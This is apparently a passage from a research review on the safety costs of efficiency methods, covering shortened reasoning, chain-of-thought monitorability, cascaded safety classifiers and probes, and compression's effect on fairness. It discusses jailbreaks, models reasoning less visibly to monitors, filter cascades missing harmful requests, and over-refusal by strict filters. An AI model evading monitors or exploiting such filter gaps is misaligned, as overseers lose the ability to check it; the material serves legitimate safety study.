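| L1-Max | 58.0% | 61.3% | 67.2% | 76.2% | 505 |
| BeConcise | 63.0% | 52.0% | 69.0% | 73.4% | 880 |
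| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 54.3% | 60.3% | 75.0% | 500 |
| Preference training | 65.0% | 55.4% | 65.6% | 75.0% | 648 |

L1-Exact aims for the target length, while L1-Max treats it as an upper limit. Both made the model much less safe and slightly better at the multilingual questions. A developer who tested only accuracy would have seen a more accurate model that cost less to run, and would not have noticed that it gave about 40 more unsafe replies to the 400 requests.

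TokenSkip did the reverse, losing 5.6 points in the multilingual test but only 3.5 in safety. With 400 requests, a difference of three or four points could well be chance, but a ten-point difference is much less likely to be. Llama Guard agreed with human judges on 90% of a sample of 513 verdicts, so its mistakes probably don't explain the losses under L1.

BeConcise, which asks the model to be brief, instead made it write more in response to harmful requests, 880 tokens rather than 682, and its replies still became less safe. Thinkless, a method that trains a model to decide when to reason, also lengthened the output of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on all three of Zeng and colleagues' tests and lowered its score on each. A method that shortens mathematical reasoning doesn't necessarily shorten other output, so some of the damage in this study can't come from shorter reasoning.

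The last row shows Zeng and colleagues' own attempt to avoid the losses. They selected pairs of answers from two public sets of human and AI preferences, keeping only those in which the better answer was also shorter. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization. Its reasoning became 19.3% shorter on two mathematics tests with no loss of accuracy. Its safety fell by 3.8 points, compared with ten for L1.

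This shows that a developer can shorten reasoning without a ten-point loss of safety, but the comparison makes the method look better than it is. On the harmful requests, it saved only 5% of the tokens, compared with 19% for L1-Exact and 27% for TokenSkip, which was about equally safe. On the harder AIME problems, its reasoning grew by 4.5 to 6.7%. The method may have lost less safety partly because it changed the reasoning so little.

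### A score that can hide a loss of safety

To compare methods across models, Zeng and colleagues combine quality and savings in an efficiency score:

E = (new score / old score)² × (old length / new length)^0.5

A value above 1 means a net benefit. The formula squares the score ratio and takes the square root of the length ratio so that losing quality counts for more than saving an equal percentage of tokens.

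That weighting is still too generous to short reasoning. QwQ-32B-Preview, a larger Qwen model, wrote 1,718 tokens per harmful request before another team's method trimmed its reasoning and 847 afterwards. (The study calls this version "pruned", but the method shortens the text and removes no weights.) Safe replies fell from 64.2% to 54.2%. The score is

(54.2 / 64.2)² × (1,718 / 847)^0.5 = 0.713 × 1.424 = 1.02

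The safety part is 0.713, a large loss. Multiplying it by the length part, 1.424, gives a small net benefit, even though the model gives 40 more unsafe replies per 400 requests. Zeng and colleagues suggest that trimming may suit models of this size, while noting that they have only one case, but the raw safety figures are evidence against this.

A model with shortened reasoning breaks even when its score ratio equals the fourth root of the ratio of new to old reasoning length. It can therefore lose 16% of its safe replies and still break even if its reasoning is halved, or 44% if its reasoning is cut to a tenth.

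The result also changes if one counts failures instead of successes. QwQ's unsafe replies rose from 35.8% to 45.8%, and putting the ratio of old to new failures into the same formula gives 0.87, a net loss. The problem is worse for safer models. If a model's safe replies fell from 99% to 95%, its unsafe replies would increase fivefold, yet a 16% cut in length would be enough to raise E above 1.

Zeng and colleagues tried nine combinations of exponents on the Qwen3-8B methods, and the verdict stayed the same in 129 of 135 cases. They did not include QwQ in this test, and its verdict is sensitive to the choice of exponents. Cubing the score ratio instead of squaring it lowers E to 0.86, and reducing the length exponent from 0.5 to 0.3 lowers it to 0.88.

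They do calculate E separately for each test and recommend publishing the raw changes beside it, which would expose a case like this. It would be simpler to fix a safety target first, as Canale does, and pick the most efficient version that meets it.

### Equal lengths, unequal safety

Of the 21 shortened versions in the study, 15 gave safe replies less often, five gave them more often and one showed no change. Results for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to reason, help separate the effect of length from that of the method.

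| Version | Tokens per harmful request | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,378 | 71.5% |
| Merged by TIES | 439 | 64.0% |
| Merged by task arithmetic | 438 | 75.2% |
| Merged by simple averaging | 224 | 75.2% |
| Preference training | 376 | 82.2% |

Two of the merged models wrote almost exactly the same amount, but one gave safe replies 11 points more often. The version with the shortest reasoning was safer than the original. These results suggest that brevity alone doesn't make models unsafe.

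The kind of damage also depends on the starting model. The L1-Exact method barely changed the safety of DeepScaleR, a model with 1.5 billion weights, but the share of unanswerable questions the model recognised fell from 51.0% to 34.6%. L1-Exact improved Qwen3-8B on the same test. A developer therefore can't rely on safety results that someone else got by using the same method on a different model.

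Zeng and colleagues offer two explanations for the losses. Training a model to be brief may overwrite weights that its refusals depend on, as other kinds of fine-tuning can. Or the model may use its reasoning to consider whether a request is harmful, so shortening that reasoning removes its chance to reconsider. The merged models fit the first explanation better, since their weights differ but their reasoning is the same length. But that explanation doesn't fit BeConcise, which changes no weights.

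### Does longer reasoning make a model safer?

The second explanation assumes that whether a model refuses is settled while it reasons. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that it is mostly settled earlier. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of four open models at the first token of their reasoning. Its balanced accuracy in predicting whether the model would refuse was 76 to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. When they fixed the first fifth of the reasoning and sampled several endings, the endings mostly led to the same outcome, either refusal or compliance.

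Ri and colleagues then ran each request 32 times with reasoning and 32 times without it. Between 70 and 97% of requests got the same majority verdict both ways. Where the verdict changed, reasoning made Qwen3-8B and two other models more willing to comply, which reduced over-refusal but also produced more harmful answers. Reasoning had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. No model improved on both over-refusal and harmful answers. If this holds more widely, a developer can remove the later part of the reasoning with little effect on refusals, as long as the training doesn't damage whatever makes the decision at the start.

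Two earlier results also suggest that shorter reasoning can work about as well for safety. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a well-constructed short chain of thought can match a long one in safety training. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) reports that models screening other models' text for harm did about as well with a single sentence of reasoning as with the original fifteen or so.

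Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, go further and argue that long reasoning can cause "alignment collapse". Their measure of alignment is unusual. They give a model mathematics and logic questions, then repeat them with irrelevant text added or with the question nested inside an invented scenario. The alignment loss rate is

(accuracy on clean questions − accuracy on disturbed questions) / accuracy on clean questions

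The table shows what nesting did to Qwen3-14B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

| Reasoning limit (tokens) | Clean questions | Nested questions | Alignment loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7% | 28.8% | 9.2% |
| 2,048 | 40.0% | 31.7% | 20.8% |
| 4,096 | 49.2% | 32.9% | 33.1% |

As the model reasons for longer, its loss rate more than triples because it has more correct answers to lose, but it still answers more nested questions correctly. The longest reasoning is therefore still the best choice here for someone who often writes confusing questions. One exception was a logic test with irrelevant text, where doubling the limit from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens lowered the same model's accuracy from 79.6% to 73.3%.

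The loss rate measures robustness, which is only part of alignment, and the test questions include no harmful requests. "Collapse" is also a strong word for a model whose accuracy on disturbed questions is mostly rising.

Wu and colleagues' refusal results matter more for safety. The models refused over 99% of plainly worded harmful requests with or without reasoning. When the researchers disguised the requests with three existing jailbreaks, reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's refusal rate by 6 to 35 percentage points. These tests switch reasoning on and off in the same model, so they are good evidence that reasoning can make a disguised request more likely to succeed. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the model's attention shifting away from the original request as the reasoning grows.

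Comparisons across many models show smaller differences. In the DeepSight evaluation, Zhang and colleagues found that models that reason and models that don't scored nearly the same on average for text safety. The reasoning models scored higher on network and information security (78% against 76%) but lower on attacks aimed at the model itself (63% against 69%) and in specialised fields (68% against 76%). With images, the reasoning models scored 56.3% and the others 53.8%, a difference Zhang and colleagues attribute to the reasoning models' ability to check a picture against the accompanying text. As with DeepSight's honesty scores, differences between developers could explain a gap of two or three points.

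### Checking a model by reading its reasoning

Even if a long chain of thought doesn't make a model safer, it can help people catch unsafe behaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can work through before it writes something down. For a long calculation or plan, it has to write intermediate results as text and read them back. A supervisor or a monitoring model can read them too. On easier tasks, the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, though it may still tend to. Korbak and colleagues warned that a length penalty could make a model skip important steps.

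Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this with the three penalties described earlier, applied to three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. They added a misleading influence to each question, then had a monitor judge from the reasoning alone whether the influence had changed the answer. Their monitorability score runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missed influences and false alarms.

In one test, the influence on the model's answer was information about the user's views. No trained model's score fell by more than 0.08, although some wrote 70% less. Even the shortest reasoning usually began by describing the user, and one sentence is enough to disclose that the user's politics affected the answer.

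In the other test, a medical question came with a claim supporting a wrong answer, such as that "most of your colleagues" favour it. Most of the drops in score were 0.1 or less, but L1 with a target of 512 tokens lowered the score by more than 0.2 in all three models, from 0.87 to 0.62 in Qwen3-4B. Some of the shortened reasoning left out the colleagues. In other cases it mentioned them as agreeing with a medical argument, which gave the monitor little evidence that they had caused the answer.

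The size of the cut predicted these losses better than the final length did. Olmo3-7B under the 512-token target wrote more than Qwen3-8B under ThinkPrune, but it scored 0.49 while Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. A developer who wants a safe limit should therefore probably set it relative to how much the model wrote before training.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured faithfulness, by which they mean how much the reasoning on one case helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar case:

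gain = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the fraction by which reading the reasoning reduces an observer's errors, so a rise in accuracy from 60% to 72% is a gain of 0.12 / 0.40, or 30%. The gain fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and penalty, mostly because the trained models became less consistent. When predicting diabetes from patient records, the original Olmo3-7B relied almost entirely on glucose and named it in its reasoning. After L1 training with a 1,000-token target, it still named glucose, but its answers followed glucose less reliably, and the gain fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. Longer explanations wouldn't restore the gain, because the model had become less predictable.

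Shortening the reasoning didn't always do damage. The group length penalty cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised the gain from 29.8% to 33.1%. The tests didn't cover agents working through long tasks, where a monitor may have the most problems to catch.

Developers may also be able to undo some of the damage from shortening reasoning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, used a length penalty to shorten GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning and had another model rate its completeness and readability from 0 to 4. On graduate-level science questions, the average rating fell from 3.794 to 3.480. They then trained the model to write reasoning from which its final output is easier to predict, without telling it what a monitor would look for. This recovered 56.3% of the loss and kept 80.2% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 23.6% of the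 loss and kept 72.5% of the savings.

### The monitorability tax

A developer can also use more computation to get reasoning that is easier to check. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes an experiment with a family of models whose pretraining computation varied by a factor of about 100. The researchers trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, then ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. They compared how well a monitor could predict the behaviour of equally capable models.

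A small model that reasoned for longer could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a larger model does more computation for each token, so it can work out more without writing it down. The small model usually needs more inference compute in total, and OpenAI calls this extra compute a monitorability tax.

Computation is roughly proportional to weights multiplied by tokens. Suppose a model with 32 billion weights solves a problem in 1,500 tokens, and a model with 8 billion needs 10,000 tokens to do equally well:

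(8 × 10,000) / (32 × 1,500) = 1.67

In this invented example, the tax is 67%, in the units Leike proposed for the alignment tax. It would be zero if the small model needed only 6,000 tokens. OpenAI marks compute multipliers on a chart of its results but doesn't give an overall figure for the tax.

OpenAI also uses the term for a loss of capability. A developer with spare computation could let the large model reason for longer instead of switching to the small one. The large model would then be somewhat more capable than the small one, but much harder to monitor. OpenAI describes the capability loss as small, again without giving a general figure. In both senses of the term, the comparison leaves out that users may wait longer for the small model.

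The result is plausible but not yet precise. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. The capability tests closely resembled the training tasks, so the tradeoff could differ for other tasks. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and variable relationship between a model's ability and how easy it is to monitor, so two equally capable models from different developers may not show the same pattern.

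Asking a model follow-up questions may be a cheaper option for occasional checks, because the developer pays for the extra tokens only when an answer needs a closer look. OpenAI's researchers asked models about their answers, such as whether they had used a hint, and gave the monitor the new reasoning along with the original. This generally improved monitoring, especially when the model had originally reasoned briefly.

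OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pretraining and some architecture changes make models better at solving problems without written reasoning. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they scale, though they call their measures imperfect. The UK's AI Security Institute has seen signs of this in its own testing, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

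*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, September 2026) reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible text. A developer who tracks only cost and capability would count such a change as an efficiency gain.

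## How cheap can safeguards become?

Developers can run a separate filter that checks each request and answer and stops the exchange if it finds something dangerous, so they don't have to rely on the model's own refusals or written reasoning. A filter doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't erode other skills as safety training sometimes does. But as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, checking everything with a comparably capable model could double the running cost. Anthropic reduced this alignment tax in a year by cutting the compute its filters use from about a quarter of a model's inference compute to about a hundredth.

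### The 2025 filters

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what a model may and may not help with. It allows explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers, and the researchers fine-tuned other models on them to tell the two apart. One of these classifiers checked each request, and another checked the answer token by token so that it could stop a harmful answer partway through.

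The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product. An improved version, aimed only at chemical weapons, used the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In automated tests, Sonnet blocked 14% of disguised harmful requests on its own and 95% with the classifiers. The classifiers increased inference compute by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

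Both figures are approximate. Sharma and colleagues estimated the computation from typical costs per token and assumed an efficient implementation. They measured refusals on 5,000 conversations, so 0.38 points is a difference of 19 conversations. The improved method also refused more ordinary traffic, about 1.74%, when its constitution covered all four kinds of weapon.

### A sturdier filter, then a cascade

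The redesign in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) began by replacing the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which judges each answer together with the request that prompted it. This catches harmful answers that look harmless on their own. Testers found serious failures about half as often, but the new filter cost about 50% more to run because it used a larger model to check the answers.

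The researchers then used a cascade. A filter that needs little computation screens all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second filter that needs more, which decides whether to block it. False alarms from the first filter use some extra computation but don't cause refusals by themselves, so the developer can set a low threshold for flagging.

An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, gives the cost as

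total = cost of cheap filter + f × cost of expensive filter

where f is the fraction of harmless traffic that the cheap filter passes on. (Harmful requests are too rare to affect the bill much.) In the 2026 cascade, the cheap filter cost about a third as much as the expensive one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the expensive filter on everything costs 1, the cascade costs

0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433

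The cheap filter accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or 77%, of that total, which matches the share that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report.

They also report that the whole system was 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier. Most of the saving came from basing the expensive filter on a newer model, which made the filter three times cheaper even without the cascade. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 the formula predicts, perhaps because the inputs are rounded. A developer who copies only the two-stage design can expect to cut the cost roughly in half.

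A cascade can also miss harmful requests that its second, more compute-intensive filter would have caught. If the first filter flags 98% of harmful requests and the second blocks 95% of those, the system blocks about 93%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that even a slightly weaker first filter could help a determined attacker. Anthropic therefore set its first filter to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from internal tests, and accepted that it would also send a good deal of harmless traffic to the second.

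### Reusing the model's own signals

Since the cheap filter made up most of the bill, the next step was to replace it with something cheaper. A language model already produces thousands of internal numbers in each layer for every token. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

probability of harm = σ(w · x + b)

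Here x is the list of internal numbers, w the list of learned weights, b a constant, and σ a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each, the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

A single token can score high by accident, so the probe averages its scores over recent tokens. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier safety testing, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two made different mistakes, and combining their scores worked better than either alone.

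In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier. The decision on those exchanges combines the scores from both. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the formula gives a total of about 0.055. That is roughly an eighth of 0.433, in line with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report for this step.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a different kind of misuse. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their cascade uses the probe's score alone when it is very high or very low, and sends the request to a language model only when the score is in between. It made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, and Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini. The saving is therefore probably not specific to Claude.

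Their main difficulty was long inputs. Suppose each token in a 50-token harmful passage scores 1, and the rest of the 10,000-token document scores 0. The average is 0.005, so a probe that averages over the whole document would miss the passage. A probe that takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens would give the document a score of 1. Changes like this let the team train only on short texts. Training on long ones would have cost over ten times as much for similar results. But the new probes did little to stop attackers who adapt to the filter.

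### What the finished system costs

The table compares the four Anthropic designs. A serious failure is a method that got detailed answers to more than five of the testers' questions about weapons.

| Design | Computation, relative to the earlier design | Serious failures found | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design (two classifiers) | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
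| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses over 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier. A rough derivation of its overhead starts from the 2025 figure, adds 50% for the exchange classifier and divides by 40:

23.7% × 1.5 / 40 ≈ 0.9%

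Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the overhead at roughly 1% "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". Both calculations therefore give a figure near 1%, but the close agreement is partly luck. The earlier design in the table used a smaller model to check answers than the 2025 system did, so 23.7% isn't quite the right starting point. The overhead also depends on the size of the model being guarded, since the same classifier adds proportionally more to the cost of running a small model than a large one like Opus.

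Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. If the filters guarded all of the company's traffic, an overhead of 23.7% would cost about $640 million, and an overhead of 1% would cost $27 million.

The redesign cut refusals by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.05%, when Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared it with a rebuilt version of the earlier design. Anthropic reports an 87% drop because it compares the new rate with the 0.38% of the 2025 version, which used different thresholds and test traffic. The final system refuses slightly more than the cascade without a probe. The 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which the filter ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that the team could count what it flagged.

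There is good evidence that the cheaper filters are no weaker than the original. Testers sent 993,000 queries to the three newer designs and found eight serious failures, compared with the roughly 19 they would have found at the earlier design's failure rate. The tests weren't identical, since the questions and rewards changed along the way, but the gap is large. Eight failures are too few to show which of the three designs is strongest.

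### Costs outside the 1%

The running cost excludes what Anthropic spent developing the filters. For the 2025 prototype, the company paid out $95,000 and invited 405 outside testers, who put in an estimated 4,700 hours. Testing the final system took about 1,700 more hours. Researchers also had to write the constitutions, generate the training data and build several versions that they later replaced.

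These costs hardly grow with use, so they matter little to a company that could save hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A developer with an inference bill of $1 million would save about $227,000 by cutting the safeguards' overhead from 23.7% to 1%, which might pay for one engineer.

A smaller developer may do better with a filter that needs more compute to run but no training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes free models that read a written policy and reason about whether a given text breaks it. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy. OpenAI uses a similar tool internally, with small classifiers selecting what it reviews, and in some launches this safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can be more accurate. The Anthropic approach therefore suits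 a developer with heavy traffic and fairly stable rules.

The 1% also covers only one kind of safety. A filter trained to recognise requests about weapons won't stop a model from flattering users, giving false answers or taking harmful actions nobody asked for. The filter also doesn't change how the model itself tends to behave. Anthropic, for example, sells one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for selected organisations, with some of the filters lifted in Mythos. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a new constitution could extend their method to misaligned behaviour by the model itself, but they tested the method only on weapons.

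### Wider filters in 2026

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it extended the filters to cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to distil the model. Flagged requests go to a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) instead of being refused. The company said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The filters had clearly become stricter, although this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of requests, because one session can contain many requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch.

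The launch announcement gives no figure for computation, so it is unclear whether the overhead stayed near 1%. Wider filters probably pass more traffic to the stage that uses more computation. If the share of traffic reaching that stage rose from 5.5% to 20% and nothing else changed, an overhead of 1% would become about 3.6%, still far below the 2025 figure.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch, knowing that the filters would block many harmless requests. It had also doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. At the end of June it added a classifier to close a gap that outside researchers had found, which made the filters flag harmless coding requests more often.

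In biology, Anthropic accepted more false alarms to release the model sooner. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months. In Leike's terms, Anthropic reduced the time-to-deployment tax by giving many users a weaker model for their biology questions. The team then rewrote the constitution with advice from experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. By August this had cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests, although professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology was still switched.

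The successor, Fable 5.1, also had a wide safety margin. Anthropic reported that the model's filters produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch but were still more likely to trigger than the filters on Opus 5, a less capable model.

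## Do small groups need more model capacity to be treated fairly?

Most of the tests described so far average over everyone who might use a model, which can hide a large loss for a small group. According to one long-standing argument, small groups need extra capacity (more weights, or more bits per weight) because their cases take more of it to store. Experiments with image classifiers give this argument some support. In language models, compression changes how a model treats different groups, but the direction of the change varies, and larger models aren't reliably steadier. A developer can often help a small group with better data or a different training target, without using a larger model.

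### Why a smaller model might fail rare cases first

A program that reads handwriting is trained on thousands of similar examples of the letter "a", so one general pattern covers nearly all of them. A few people write an "a" that shares little with the rest, and the program has to store something specific to read it correctly. A smaller program can store less. Ordinary training and pruning are designed to keep the average error low, and misreading the unusual letter barely raises that average.

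Suppose a developer compresses a model and tests it on 1,000 cases, 950 from a majority and 50 from a minority.

| | Majority correct | Minority correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 910 of 950 (95.8%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 950 (95%) |
| After | 910 of 950 (95.8%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 940 (94%) |

The developer sees accuracy fall by one point, while the minority has lost a quarter of its correct answers.

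### Feldman's theory of memorisation

The argument got its mathematical form from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* He treats data as a mixture of many kinds of case, a few of them common and a long tail of them rare. For each training example, he defines

memorisation = chance of the right label with the example in the training set − chance without it

If a model labels a photograph correctly 90% of the time after training on it and 20% of the time otherwise, the photograph's memorisation score is 0.7.

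Suppose a training set contains a single picture of a bird seen from below. Such pictures may be just common enough to turn up again, in which case memorising this one helps, or it may be an outlier that never recurs. A learner can't distinguish useful examples from outliers when it has seen only one of each, so it has to memorise both to avoid missing the useful ones. In one of Feldman's examples, with 50,000 kinds of case and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the training examples are the only one of their kind. A learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about seven percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner.

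Feldman then limits memorisation to 0.5, as compression might, and works out the cost for different groups.

| Kinds of case in the group | Training examples | Error of the best possible learner | Extra error from limited memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

The limit harms both the group with fewer examples and the more varied group in the last row more than twice as much, although the varied group has as many examples as the first. A group can therefore be harmed because its members vary a lot, even if it isn't small.

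The same figures also weaken the case for extra capacity. With limited memorisation, the first group's error is 3.3% and the second's is 14.8%, a gap of 11.5 points. Unlimited memorisation would remove only two of those points. The other 9.5 come from the shortage of examples, which a larger model would not fix.

Feldman's calculation also assumes that a learner can't work out the label of one kind of case from the others. Real cases usually share some features, which reduces the need to memorise. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first check of the theory on language tasks, and *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare data also helps a model combine rare features. But according to a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is still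 unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets.

When training data are private, memorisation can reveal individual records. Training methods that prevent this also limit what a model can memorise, so by Feldman's argument they can harm small groups at any model size.

### What pruned image models forget

The first large experiments came from Google, in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019). At each level of pruning, the researchers trained 30 image classifiers on ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes. They then counted the classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the overall accuracy did.

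| Version | Overall accuracy | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.7% | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% pruned | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.6% | 637 |
| Quantized to 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.5% | 119 |

With 1,000 classes and a 5% significance threshold, about 50 classes would show a significant change by chance alone, so the result for 30% pruning is weak evidence of a real effect. The results for 70% and 90% pruning are far beyond chance. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain, as expected from the rare-case argument. Quantization did less damage than heavy pruning.

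In a follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to say whether a celebrity in a photograph was blond. Blond women made up 14% of the training pictures and blond men only 0.85%. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. The paper stresses that false positives rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women. These are relative changes, and the corresponding error rates show a less clear pattern.

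| Group | All errors | Non-blond people labelled blond | Blond people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2.4% → 3.0% | 0.9% → 1.4% | 62.7% → 67.9% |
| Women | 7.2% → 8.9% | 4.1% → 4.4% | 19.1% → 26.8% |
| Younger people | 5.2% → 6.2% | 2.6% → 2.7% | 21.4% → 28.6% |
| Older people | 5.7% → 7.8% | 3.2% → 4.3% | 24.5% → 33.1% |

The striking rise for men is half a percentage point among men who are not blond, who are common in the data. Blond men are rare, and the pruned models missed more of them, but the increase was smaller than for blond women. Age fits the argument better, since results worsened more on every measure for older people, the smaller group.

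Before pruning, the model already missed 63% of blond men, and pruning made this slightly worse. Restoring the pruned weights would still leave the model missing most of them.

### Why pruning can hit one group harder

Tran, Fioretto and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, explain the unequal damage with a bound on how much a group's loss (the error that training tries to reduce) can rise. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

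rise in loss ≤ slope × d + ½ × curvature × d²

where d is how far pruning moves the weights. The slope is how fast the group's loss changes as the weights start to move, and the curvature is how quickly that slope itself changes.

Training ends roughly where the slope of the loss, averaged over all the data, is zero. With 950 majority and 50 minority cases, the two groups' slopes can cancel only if the minority's is 19 times as steep and points the other way. A slight change in the weights that helps the majority then raises the average minority member's loss by 19 times as much as it lowers the average majority member's. The loss tends to have high curvature for groups with many borderline cases, where the model is almost undecided and a small change in the weights changes its answer.

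Tran and colleagues tested this on UTKFace, a set of face photographs that the model had to sort by ethnicity. As they pruned more weights, accuracy held steady or rose for white people, who made up 42% of the pictures, but dropped sharply for "Others", who made up 7%. The theory predicts this drop for a small group, although a catch-all category is also likely to be unusually varied.

### Stereotypes are a separate problem

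In these image tests, a model is fair if it is equally accurate for different groups. Most fairness tests of language models instead measure whether the model repeats stereotypes. The rare-case argument mostly doesn't apply to stereotypes, because they are common patterns in the training text that a small model can learn easily.

Compression could still bring out stereotypes by damaging what the model learned later in training. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) gave three models 12,148 ambiguous questions about people of different ages, religions and other groups. The correct answer was always "unknown". When compressed to 3 bits, the models gave at least one stereotyped answer in five tries on 6 to 21% of the questions that the originals had never answered with a stereotype. At 4 bits, they did so on 2 to 6%.

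Those percentages can only go up, because they cover just the questions that started with no stereotyped answers. On questions where the original models nearly always gave the stereotyped answer, the rate fell from 96% to 71%. The averages over all questions are a better guide. The paper reports the first two rows below, and the third follows by subtraction.

| Answer | 16 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
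| "Unknown" (correct) | 76.4% | 63.1% |
| Stereotyped group | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Other group | 6.1% | 12.7% |

Rath and Maliakkal conclude that compressed models fall back on stereotypes from pretraining, but the results look more like guessing. The share of "unknown" answers fell by 13 points, and the two wrong answers gained almost equally. Among answers that named a group, the stereotyped share fell from 74% to 66%. Compression still does harm, because a user who asks such a question will get a stereotyped answer more often.

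Capacity doesn't explain the differences between the models well. The smallest, Phi-3.5-mini, did worst, with 21% of its previously clean questions affected. But Mistral-7B reached 18% and Qwen2.5-7B only 6%, although they are about the same size.

A broader study is even harder to reconcile with the capacity argument. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared 50 quantized models with their ten originals, which had 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased even where the average bias score didn't change significantly. Bias worsened by as much as 18.6% for some groups and improved by as much as 14.1% for others. If lack of capacity were the main cause, larger models should have changed less and bias should have worsened for the same groups each time, but neither happened consistently.

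Uncertainty did predict which answers switched. Answers the original model was unsure about were 3 to 11 times more likely to switch, and when Hua and colleagues trained a model to be less certain, more of its answers switched. This fits what Tran and colleagues say about borderline cases, but not what they say about group size.

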